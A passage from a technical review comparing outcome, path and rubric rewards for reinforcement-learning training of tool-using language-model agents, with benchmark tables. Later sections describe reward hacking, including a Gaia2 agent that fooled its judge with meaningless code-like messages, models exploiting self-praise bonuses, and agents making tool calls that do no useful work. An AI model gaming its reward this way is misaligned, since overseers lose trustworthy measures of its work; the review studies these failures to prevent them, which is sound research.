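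The solvers also have to be independent, which five samples from one model are not. Shi and colleagues' system, which keeps the steps that most of about six plans share, has this weakness if one model drafts all the plans. *GenRubric*'s training method has it too. It samples eight rubrics for a request from the same model, has another model write an answer to fit each one, and rewards a rubric if its answer also scores well under the others. This works well for coverage, and for the 8-billion-parameter version, this reward alone raised the correlation with expert rankings from 0.32 to 0.44. But if all eight rubrics require the same unnecessary tool, an answer that uses it will score well under all of them. Solvers from different companies are better, though they may share habits from similar training data.

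*Co-ReAct* (2026) uses a consensus of experts instead. It trains a rubric generator on points where an agent could take several actions, and rewards a rubric for ranking those actions as the experts do. A rubric that sounds plausible but ranks actions no better than chance gets half the maximum reward, and only one that matches the experts' order gets all of it. This directly penalises a generator whose preferences differ from the experts'. Ranking works less well when two actions are equally good. Unless ties are allowed, one action has to come first, and a filter might then treat the other as a mistake.

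Expert review catches different faults. A specialist may know that the policy accepts a second identity check, which sampling could not establish. But experts have habits too, and a reviewer who also reads the calendars one by one may see nothing wrong with a criterion that requires it. In tests by Skalnes and colleagues, HealthBench's expert rubrics scored a physician's answer above a deliberately poor one only about 60% of the time, which adds to the doubts about those rubrics. The poor answers came from a small model instructed to satisfy a rubric for a different request.

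Reviewers will probably find more bias in a rubric if they also use it to grade a successful run that took a different route. A cheaper way to use experts is to give the generator their rubrics as examples. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves human-written rubrics for similar requests before it writes a new one. Of the methods it compares, this one came closest to matching scores from human rubrics, although the correlations for all the methods were moderate (0.33 to 0.55). For agentic tasks, the examples would need to state the purpose of each step, or the generator might copy the experts' tool names.

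A developer who already uses a filter can check for this bias without changing any rubrics. They group the runs that pass the outcome check by the tools used, then compare the share of each group that the filter keeps. In the meeting example, it would keep all 60 calendar runs and 20 of the 40 common-slot runs. This gap doesn't prove that the rubric is biased, because the common-slot runs may have broken a rule more often. Reading the 20 rejected runs would show whether they did, and the developer can return any valid runs to the training data.

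## Training experiments with outcome, path and rubric rewards

A filter only determines which attempts a model will imitate. In reinforcement learning, the score of every attempt, including failed ones, changes the agent, so mistakes in a rubric have a more direct effect.

### From scores to a training signal

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The agent attempts the same task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

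advantage = (attempt's score − group's mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Suppose an agent tries four times to reschedule a meeting and fails each time. An outcome-only check gives every attempt 0. A rubric with five criteria worth 0.2 each gives partial credit:

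| Attempt | Outcome score | Advantage | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

With the outcome check, all four scores equal the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the rubric, it learns to act more like attempt 4 and less like attempt 1.

This helps only if attempt 4 was the best of the four. Suppose it met its third criterion by telling everyone about a new time that it never entered in the calendar. Most people would call that the worst attempt, but training would push the model towards it as strongly as it would towards real progress. The outcome check would at least have left the model unchanged.

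Dividing by the standard deviation also removes how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce the same advantages as the scores in the table. If four attempts are equally bad and the judge's scores differ slightly by chance, training still updates the model at full strength, but in a random direction.

Outcome scores work well when a group contains both successes and failures. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1.7 and each failure gets −0.6. The case for partial credit is therefore strongest when most groups contain no success, which is common early in the training of small models. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B on several long tasks. The model failed in 96.5% of the attempts, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success.

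### Rewards for following a reference path

One way to give partial credit is to compare the agent's tool calls with a reference solution. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, combine this comparison with a check of the final state:

reward = α × path match + (1 − α) × state match − γ × length penalty

The path match runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agent's calls follow the reference. The state match compares the final databases, and the penalty discourages unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The designer chooses α and γ. The pipeline makes the path match less rigid by removing redundant calls from the reference and marking arguments whose values don't matter.

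The choice of α can decide which attempt wins. Suppose the reference for the meeting has five calls, and the path match is the share of them that the agent makes. Run A replaces the two calendar calls with find_common_slot and moves the meeting to a suitable time. It matches three of five calls, and its final state is correct. Run B copies the reference but enters the wrong time, so it matches four of five calls and its final state is wrong. Ignoring the length penalty:

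| Value of α | Run A: different route, correct result | Run B: same route, wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state only) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 (path only) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An agent trained with a path-only reward learns to prefer the wrong result. On requests that only require looking something up, an agent that does nothing gets full marks under a state-only reward.

Xu and colleagues tested five values of α on the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests tool calls and grades them with code. A value of 0.5 gave the highest peak accuracy, 41.4%, and both extremes did worse. Only the reward changed between runs, which makes the comparison useful evidence. But the word "peak" suggests that the team compared each run's best result on the test itself, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate more.

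The pipeline's total gains are larger, and most of them don't come from this reward. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the models to imitate solutions by a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The table shows accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks:

| Model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.8% | 18.3% | 23.3% | 28.4% |
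| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 41.4% | 44.3% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.3% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 49.0% |

For every model, imitation alone did better than reinforcement learning alone. For Qwen3-4B, imitation accounted for almost 11 of the 15 points gained. The mixed reward then added 2.5 to 5 points.

The results on τ²-bench are less encouraging. Reinforcement learning alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score there from 32.3% to 29.1%. Even after both stages, all three models scored lower on the telecom tasks than before training, and Qwen3-8B's score fell from 21.9% to 13.2%.

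### Partial credit without a reference path

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, give partial credit for calls that work, whichever route the agent takes. Code awards up to 10 points, which the team then scales to between 0 and 1:

- 1 point if the agent's output has a valid format
- 1 point if every tool it names exists
- up to 1 point for correct parameters and up to 1 for correct data types, with 0.25 off for each mistake
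- 1 point if every call runs without an error
- 5 points for the correct final answer

If the format is invalid, the attempt gets no points. If the agent invents a tool, it loses all three points for names, parameters and types.

If a user asks for the weather at the destination of their next flight, an agent that invents a tool gets 1 point out of 10. An agent that uses real tools but gets a parameter name wrong, so that the call fails, gets 3.75. An agent whose calls all run but that reports the weather in the wrong city gets 5. An outcome-only reward would score all three the same if they all used a valid format.

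In separate runs, the team trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, with an outcome reward that checks only the format and final answer, and with ToolRL, an earlier reward that compares the agent's calls with a reference path. The optimiser and number of attempts were the same in each run. The main test was DepthBench, the team's own benchmark, which groups requests by how many dependent tool calls they need. None of its tools appeared in training.

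| Reward | DepthBench, all tasks | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls | BFCL, third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.5% | 48.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Outcome | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 66.3% |
| Reference path (ToolRL) | 67.5% | 90.0% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Valid calls and outcome (TIER) | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 68.9% |

The first two rows closely match what we would expect from how advantages are calculated. The untrained model solves about half of the one-call tasks, so its groups contain both successes and failures, and training with the outcome reward raises accuracy to 94%. The untrained model solves none of the longer tasks, so all the rewards in its groups are zero, and training with the outcome reward barely helps.

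The starting point made this an especially hard case for outcome rewards. With three worked examples in its prompt, the same untrained model solved 72% of two-call tasks and 50% of six-call tasks. If training had started from a model that could already solve tasks at these rates, for example after some imitation training, an outcome reward would have had many successful attempts to reinforce.

The advantage is also much smaller outside DepthBench. TIER's reward beat the outcome reward by 2.6 points on BFCL. DepthBench's training and test tasks use different tools but the same style of request and the same simulated environment, so its scores probably overstate the gain a developer would see elsewhere.

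Kulkarni and colleagues attribute ToolRL's poor results to its penalty for valid alternatives. This may be true on DepthBench, but it doesn't fully account for the collapse on BFCL, where the ToolRL model handled fewer than 1% of the requests that no tool suited, compared with 79% for the untrained model. It isn't obvious why penalising alternative routes would make an agent call tools it doesn't need, so something else may have gone wrong in that run. Xu and colleagues' reward, which gives half its weight to the path, raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score on BFCL by 8 points without any imitation.

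The parts of TIER's reward also depend on one another. Accuracy on DepthBench fell to 71.3% without the points for successful execution. Without the points for tool names, parameters and types, the model began sending most requests to a few tools that rarely fail, so accuracy fell to 63.6%, slightly below its level with the outcome reward.

TIER requires a known correct answer for every training task and tools that an agent can safely call thousands of times. When both are available, TIER avoids the cost and errors of a judge. Tasks such as writing a newsletter have no single correct answer, so training on them requires something closer to a rubric.

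### Rubrics compared with unit tests

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment on rubric rewards. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine apps in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code. AppWorld's unit tests check whether a task succeeded. The team used these tests as the reward in one run and hid them from the other runs, which relied on rubrics. They then used unit tests to grade all the agents on new tasks.

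GPT-5.4 writes the rubrics during training. It drafts criteria from the task, reads each of the agent's six attempts, and adds the sub-goals and mistakes it finds there. It merges these into one rubric, which it applies to all six attempts. The reward is:

reward = (criteria passed − criteria failed) ÷ (criteria passed + criteria failed)

An attempt that passes six criteria and fails two scores 0.5. Criteria that don't apply to an attempt don't count, and the system discards any criterion that no attempt failed.

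Rosset and colleagues warn that a model that sees an attempt while writing the rubric tends to fit the criteria to that attempt. Using one rubric for the whole group reduces this problem, because a criterion that suits one attempt also applies to the other five.

The complete method also changes how training distributes the advantage among an agent's steps. The table includes versions with and without this "step credit", and versions with a fixed list of 21 criteria for all tasks:

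| Reward | AppWorld, normal (168 tasks) | AppWorld, harder (417 tasks) | τ-bench, banking (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Random scores | 74.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Unit tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Task rubric | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| Task rubric, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
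| DRACO with the agent's own model as judge | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |

The abstract reports a gain of 5.3 points for DRACO over the unit-test reward, but the two methods differ in both the reward and how training uses it. The fairest test of the reward alone compares the task rubric without step credit to the unit tests. The rubric scored 2.1 points higher on the normal tasks and 0.6 lower on the harder ones. This suggests that a rubric written by a strong model worked about as well as the real tests, which is still impressive because the reward never had access to them.

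Training with random scores raised the result by 4.6 points, although these scores contain no information about which attempts are good. Comparing a model trained with the rubric to an untrained model would also count those points as part of the rubric's effect.

Much of DRACO's lead may come from the knowledge of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the agent that can recognise mistakes the agent can't. When the agent's own model wrote the rubrics and judged the attempts, the lead over unit tests on the normal tasks fell from 5.3 points to 1.1, and the cost of judging fell from $1,607 to $316. In a check of about 60,000 verdicts, a simpler version of this judge passed 30% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. This suggests that the agent's model judges its own work leniently, but training on its verdicts still matched training on unit tests.

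Results for an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, are less favourable to rubrics. DRACO raised its success rate on the normal tasks from 35.7% to 62.9%, while SALT, an earlier method that combines unit tests with a form of step credit, reached 66.2%. The training setups differ, but SALT's result suggests that outcome rewards can also work better when credit is distributed better across steps.

Training mostly made Qwen3.6-27B more consistent at tasks it could already solve sometimes. The share of normal tasks it solved in all three attempts rose by 25 percentage points, while the share it solved at least once in three attempts rose by only 4.

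The team trained the model only once with each reward, so the variation between runs is unknown. A difference of 2.1 points on 168 tasks amounts to fewer than four tasks. The τ-bench figures are the least certain, with about four or five tasks separating DRACO from the untrained model. GPT-5.4 also played the customer and served as a judge there, an overlap between training and testing that the AppWorld results don't have.

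### Credit for individual steps

In ordinary GRPO, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent searches well, makes a pointless call and then finishes the task, training encourages all three steps equally.

For each criterion, DRACO's judge names the steps that led to its verdict. A step's quality is the pass rate of the criteria for which it is named. Higher-quality steps get more of the credit when an attempt has a positive advantage, and lower-quality steps get more of the blame when the advantage is negative.

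For example, an attempt might have three steps of equal length, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the attempt's advantage is 1, the steps get advantages of 2, 1 and 0 instead of 1 each. If it is −1, they get 0, −1 and −2. The method redistributes credit among the steps without changing the total.

In the AppWorld experiment, step credit with a task-specific rubric added 3.2 points on the normal tasks and 2.2 on the harder ones. With the fixed rubric, it added 0.8 points on the normal tasks and lowered scores by 1.1 on the harder ones. One likely reason is that general criteria can rarely be tied to a particular step. The fixed rubric also did little to distinguish between attempts after about 25 training steps, because by then the agent was passing around 95% of its criteria.

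Gandhi and colleagues didn't check whether the judge correctly identifies the steps at fault. They note that an agent can improve even when the wrong steps get credit, so the better results don't show that the judge is accurate.

Zhang and colleagues use rubrics to supplement the outcome reward instead of replacing it. Before training, a language model writes a list of criteria for each type of task, in three groups. Evidence criteria reward finding relevant information, execution criteria reward completing a necessary action, and invalidity criteria penalise actions that the environment can't carry out. No judge model runs during training. The reward for each step is:

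step reward = outcome (last step only) + 0.2 × credit for all criteria the step meets + 0.8 × credit for criteria met for the first time

Credit is given only the first time because an agent looking for an apple could otherwise earn the same points every time it looked at the apple. Penalties for invalid actions apply only to the part with a weight of 0.2. When no attempt in a group succeeds, the part of the advantage that compares whole attempts is zero, and nearly all of the signal comes from the rubric.

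The team tested the method on ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both environments check success automatically. The table gives averages over three training runs:

| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
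| GiGPO, outcome only | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO, outcome only | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA, outcome and rubric | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

GiGPO is the closest comparison to TRCA, which borrows its method of comparing steps taken in similar situations. The rubric appears to add 4 to 5 points over GiGPO on ALFWorld and 11 to 13 on WebShop. The WebShop figure probably overstates the rubric's effect, since GiGPO did worse there than plain GRPO. GraphGPO uses no rubric and credits steps according to how they connect to successful attempts. TRCA beats it by about 3 points on WebShop, but the difference between them on ALFWorld is within the variation between runs.

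If the rubric helps mainly when successes are rare, weaker models should gain more from it, and the results lean that way. TRCA's lead over GiGPO was larger for the smaller model on both tests. The same was true on seven sets of search questions, where code compares the agent's answer with the correct one. TRCA led there by 3.3 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 1.2 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. TRCA also learned faster on some tasks. On two-object household tasks, it reached 69% after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached 47% after 6,400.

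### Rubrics compared with a general judge

Many tasks have no unit tests, so a developer without a rubric would probably ask a judge for one overall score. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with single overall scores for agents that choose from hundreds of tools. They trained on the 304 tasks, out of more than 1,000, on which a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored at least 4 out of 10.

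GPT-5 wrote one rubric per task before training, and it stayed fixed. The criteria fall into four categories: whether the agent fulfilled the task, chose suitable tools, based its answer on the tools' results, and supplied accurate parameters. The judge gives each criterion a score from 0 to 1. Then:

category score = weighted average of the category's criterion scores

reward = weighted sum of the four category scores

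Fulfilling the task has a higher weight than the other categories. The table shows how well the agents fulfilled 104 new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.33 | 2.73 |
| Overall score from GPT-4o | 3.02 | 3.25 |
| Overall score from Qwen3-30B | 2.84 | 3.12 |
| Rubric, judged by GPT-4o | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Rubric, judged by Qwen3-30B | 3.18 | 3.87 |

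With the same judge, the rubric did better in all four comparisons, by 0.11 to 0.75 points. A fixed rubric may make the judge more consistent across attempts at the same task. This matters because GRPO treats a score difference caused by inconsistent standards as a real difference in quality.

However, the grader for the final test is another language model, o4-mini, rather than code, and its instructions cover the same four categories as the training rubrics. Using a separate model means that the training judge doesn't also grade the final results, and Gupta and colleagues argue that this rules out evaluation bias. But bias could remain, because agents trained on the rubrics practised satisfying a language model in those four categories, and language models often share preferences and errors. Testing the agents on tasks with checkable results would show how much of the improvement a user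 would notice.

The differences may also be partly noise. Surprisingly, Qwen3-30B was a better rubric judge than GPT-4o by 0.44 points for Qwen3-4B, but only slightly better for Qwen2.5-7B. Repeated training runs would show whether this effect is real.

### Rubrics for safe behaviour

Rewarding safety is difficult because an agent can avoid harm by refusing everything. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric that covers both safety and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes yes-or-no criteria for each task under four headings: safe choice of tools, safe arguments, safe final response, and helpfulness. Code checks all the criteria except whether the agent refused, which a judge decides.

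dimension score = 2 × (weighted share of criteria met) − 1

reward = weighted average of the dimension scores

An agent that meets three of four equally weighted criteria in a dimension scores 0.5 on it, and one that meets none scores −1. An attempt loses 0.6 if the agent leaves out its reasoning before the final response, and an attempt that runs out of space gets −0.5 in total. If the agent breaks certain strict criteria, it gets a penalty score for the whole dimension, which is a milder version of a gate.

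The team trained models on 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful requests and only 118 were ordinary ones. They compared the rubric with two simpler rewards. One follows a fixed rule, such as refusing harmful requests without calling any tool. The other is a verdict from a guard model, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content. "Risk" in the table is the average of four measures of unsafe behaviour, so lower is better, and BFCL shows whether the agent can still use tools:

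| Reward | Risk, Qwen3-8B | BFCL, Qwen3-8B | Risk, Qwen3-14B | BFCL, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.7% | 83.7% | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Fixed rule | 24.2% | 80.8% | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| Guard model | 26.0% | 79.2% | 27.7% | 82.3% |
| Rubric (RUBAS) | 15.9% | 79.5% | 24.8% | 82.5% |

The rubric has a clear advantage with Qwen3-8B and a small one with Qwen3-14B. All three rewards cut the risk by about half or more and lowered BFCL scores by about 3 to 5 points, so most of the safety improvement doesn't require a rubric. Loye and colleagues chose the weights of the four dimensions through ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, and this tuning may have helped the rubric.

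The results for a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, are a stronger reason to prefer the rubric. When trained with either the fixed rule or the guard model, it ended up repeating text or failing to call tools, and it scored 0% on BFCL. Repeating such failed runs with two more random seeds gave the same result. Training with the rubric lowered the model's risk from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly raised its BFCL score. The rubric's helpfulness criteria may have prevented this failure, but that isn't certain because the fixed rule also rewards tool use on ordinary requests.

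Results also depend on how training uses the scores. The team used the same rubric to pick the best and worst of 12 responses to each task, then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the best one. The trained model's risk was 37.6%, and its BFCL score was only 60.7%. Preference pairs worked well with Ding's rubrics, so the method isn't generally at fault. But these pairs came from a fixed set of responses, whereas in GRPO the agent keeps making new attempts as it changes.

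### Gains from better tasks and stronger teachers

Some of the largest gains come from experiments that change the training tasks and the reward together. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on about 15,000 synthetic tasks, like the newsletter for an elderly resident, and about 4,000 maths and search problems. They graded the maths and search problems by the final answer. For the synthetic tasks, they used their gated average of sub-goals and user interactions, which is zero if the agent does anything forbidden.

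Qwen3-30B-A3B judges the attempts during training. The final tests instead check whether the agent left the environment in the correct state, so their results are better evidence of real ability than scores from another judge would be.

Lyu and colleagues didn't test a different reward on the same tasks. They did vary the tasks. In the full version, the agent gets an incomplete request and has to ask the user for the missing details. In a simpler version, the request contains everything. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

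| Training tasks | τ²-bench, airline | τ²-bench, telecom | τ²-bench, retail | BFCL, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.5% | 28.1% |
| Maths and search only | 22.0% | 26.1% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| With complete tool-use requests | 22.0% | 28.9% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| With incomplete tool-use requests | 34.5% | 38.2% | 57.2% | 42.6% |

The maths and search problems account for a large part of the improvement, although they involve no customer service and no rubric. Adding thousands of tool-use tasks with complete requests made almost no difference. The big gains on τ²-bench came from hiding information the agent had to ask for. Customers in τ²-bench also reveal details only when the agent asks, so the test rewards this skill directly.

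The rubric may still have been necessary, because its user-interaction criteria give the agent credit for asking the user questions. An outcome reward might have taught the same habit more slowly, since an agent that never asks would rarely finish the task. The experiment can't show which is true.

A stronger model, Qwen3-235B, designed the tasks and tools and provided the example attempts behind the rubrics. Rubrics based on two attempts worked about as well as rubrics based on four. Training the small model to imitate Qwen3-235B's own solutions produced much smaller gains from the same amount of data, so copying alone doesn't explain the improvement from rubrics. But the rubrics' choice of sub-goals still comes from the larger model.

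Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, on CoreCraft's office tasks, using rubrics written by experts. Its pass rate on new CoreCraft tasks, also graded with expert rubrics, rose from about 25% to 37%. The model also improved by 4 to 8 points on three outside tests of tool use, including τ²-bench's retail tasks, so the improvement isn't limited to satisfying CoreCraft's graders. These figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they don't separate the effects of the expert rubrics, the realistic tasks and the extra practice with tools.

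A developer could separate these effects by training the same model on the same tasks twice, once with the rubric as the reward and once with a single overall score from the same judge. If the tasks run on real software with a database, as in AppWorld, a third run could use code that checks the database's final state. Lyu and colleagues' tasks don't allow this third run because a language model simulates the tools, so there is no database to check.

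## Training runs in which the rubric score and real success diverge

A verifier that is accurate enough to compare agents on a benchmark may still fail as a training reward. The agents in a benchmark comparison were not trained against the verifier. Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that the verifier wrongly passes more likely, so the agent learns to exploit the verifier's errors. This is called reward hacking, and it raises the score without a matching rise in real success.

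### How rare successes magnify errors

When an agent rarely succeeds, most of the attempts a verifier passes can be failures, even before the agent learns to exploit the verifier. On its external test set, the Universal Verifier passed 69% of successful outcomes and 8% of failed ones. At those rates, if 50 of an agent's 1,000 attempts succeed, the verifier passes about 35 of the successes and 76 of the 950 failures, so about 69% of the attempts it rewards are failures. At the rates from its internal set (68% and 1%), 22% of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

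| Attempts that truly succeed | False share of passes, 8% false positive rate | False share of passes, 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 22% |
| 20% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

GRPO rewards a false pass as much as a real success. If an agent with a 5% success rate tries each task eight times, all eight attempts fail in about 66% of groups. With a perfect verifier, these all-fail groups would have no effect on the model. With an 8% false positive rate and independent errors, about half of them contain at least one false pass. A single pass among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.6, whether it is real or false.

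The false positive rate also changes during training. Suppose all of the 8% comes from one behavior, such as stating that a booking is confirmed when it isn't. If training spreads that behavior to half of the failed attempts, the false positive rate rises to 50%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

### The judge in Gaia2

A similar gap between score and real success appeared during work on Gaia2, a benchmark of 800 tasks on a simulated phone, and ARE, the platform it runs on. *ARE* (2025) describes a verifier that compares every change the agent makes, such as a sent message or a new calendar event, with a solution written by a person. Code checks details that must match exactly, and a judge checks flexible content such as the wording of a message.

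*Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent trained with this verifier as a reward learned to fool the judge on search tasks. The only change these tasks require is a message with the answer, so the reward depends heavily on how the judge assesses that message. The agent began to send increasingly complex, code-like text with no meaningful answer, and the judge accepted it. The developers then added a general check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. They don't report how often it occurred before the fix.

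On 450 human-labelled attempts, 99% of the verifier's passes were correct, and it caught 95% of the successes. A plain judge that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt was correct in only 53% of its passes. The 99% figure is probably for the verifier after the fix. Either way, the attempts came from various models running the benchmark, so these results don't measure how accurate the verifier would be on an agent trained against it.

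### How far apart the scores drift

Most measurements of this divergence come from written answers, not agents. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off.

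Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

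In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar turning point with Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't used in training, graded the model's answers on a difficult part of HealthBench. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, although Sonnet's errors might also have changed as the answers did.

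Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known flaw into the reward to test cause and effect. They added a bonus whenever an answer had one irrelevant feature, such as praise of itself, and tracked the ordinary score separately. Qwen3-4B came to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere between step 68 and step 478, so a run that looks clean at step 200 may still go wrong later. The exploitation started earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. On HealthBench, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training.

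### Three causes

**The judge passes criteria that the answer doesn't meet.** Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 criteria that the training judge had passed and the whole panel had rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Splitting criteria into single requirements should reduce the first type of error, but probably not the other two.

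**The criteria omit something important.** With the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content.

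Adding up the criteria can make this worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, that test whether the answer gets the main decision right. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training didn't make answers worse in every domain, since judges without a rubric preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue.

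**Agents can satisfy process criteria with tool calls that do no useful work.** *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent can meet a requirement to fix and retry by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool and then guess the answer from what they already know.

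Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents rewarded only for the format of their output and their final answer. During training, one agent came to rely on fewer and fewer of its tools, which the team interpret as a sign that it was calling tools without using the results. That is weak evidence, because an agent may also use fewer tools when one works best. A better test is to change what a tool returns and see whether the agent's reasoning or answer changes.

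Regrading can help separate the other two causes. If a stronger judge using the same rubric gives much lower scores, the training judge is probably the cause. If the stronger judge gives similar scores but judges without the rubric prefer the old model, the criteria are probably incomplete.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find such gaps before training starts, and they distinguish two defects in generated rubrics. A rubric may omit an essential criterion, so that an answer naming Paris as the capital of France gets full marks even if it places Paris in Asia. A criterion may also be underspecified. For example, a criterion that asks for a definition of convergence without stating what the definition must contain will pass a wrong definition.

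Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a generated rubric and repeats these steps:

1. An attacker writes a deliberately flawed answer and names the flaw.
2. The verifier grades it. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric.
5. The system accepts the revision if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are intact.

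The process runs for up to seven rounds. Like the counterexample tests in *Reward Engine* and *Rubricon*, it depends on models to recognise bad work, and a mistake by the judge in step 3 can end up in the rubric.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best alternative method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing flawed answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric without a deliberate flaw. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

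The team then trained three models with rubrics for 2,000 chat requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a chat test, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate after correcting for length was 24.3% with RubricArmor's rubrics and 18.2% with the original ones. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.4% and 41.7%. Because longer answers are a common exploit, this lead is indirect evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking. Direct evidence would require regular checks by an independent judge during training. An agent can also fail in ways that a written answer can't, such as changing the wrong record, and the attacker would need a working environment to imitate those failures.

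### One model as author, worker and judge

Self-grading looks like the easiest reward to exploit, because a model could write easy criteria and then grade itself generously. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model splits a task into subtasks and passes each one to another copy of itself. Before the copy starts, the parent writes a weighted rubric for the subtask, which then stays fixed. The same model later scores the result, and an unfinished subtask gets zero.

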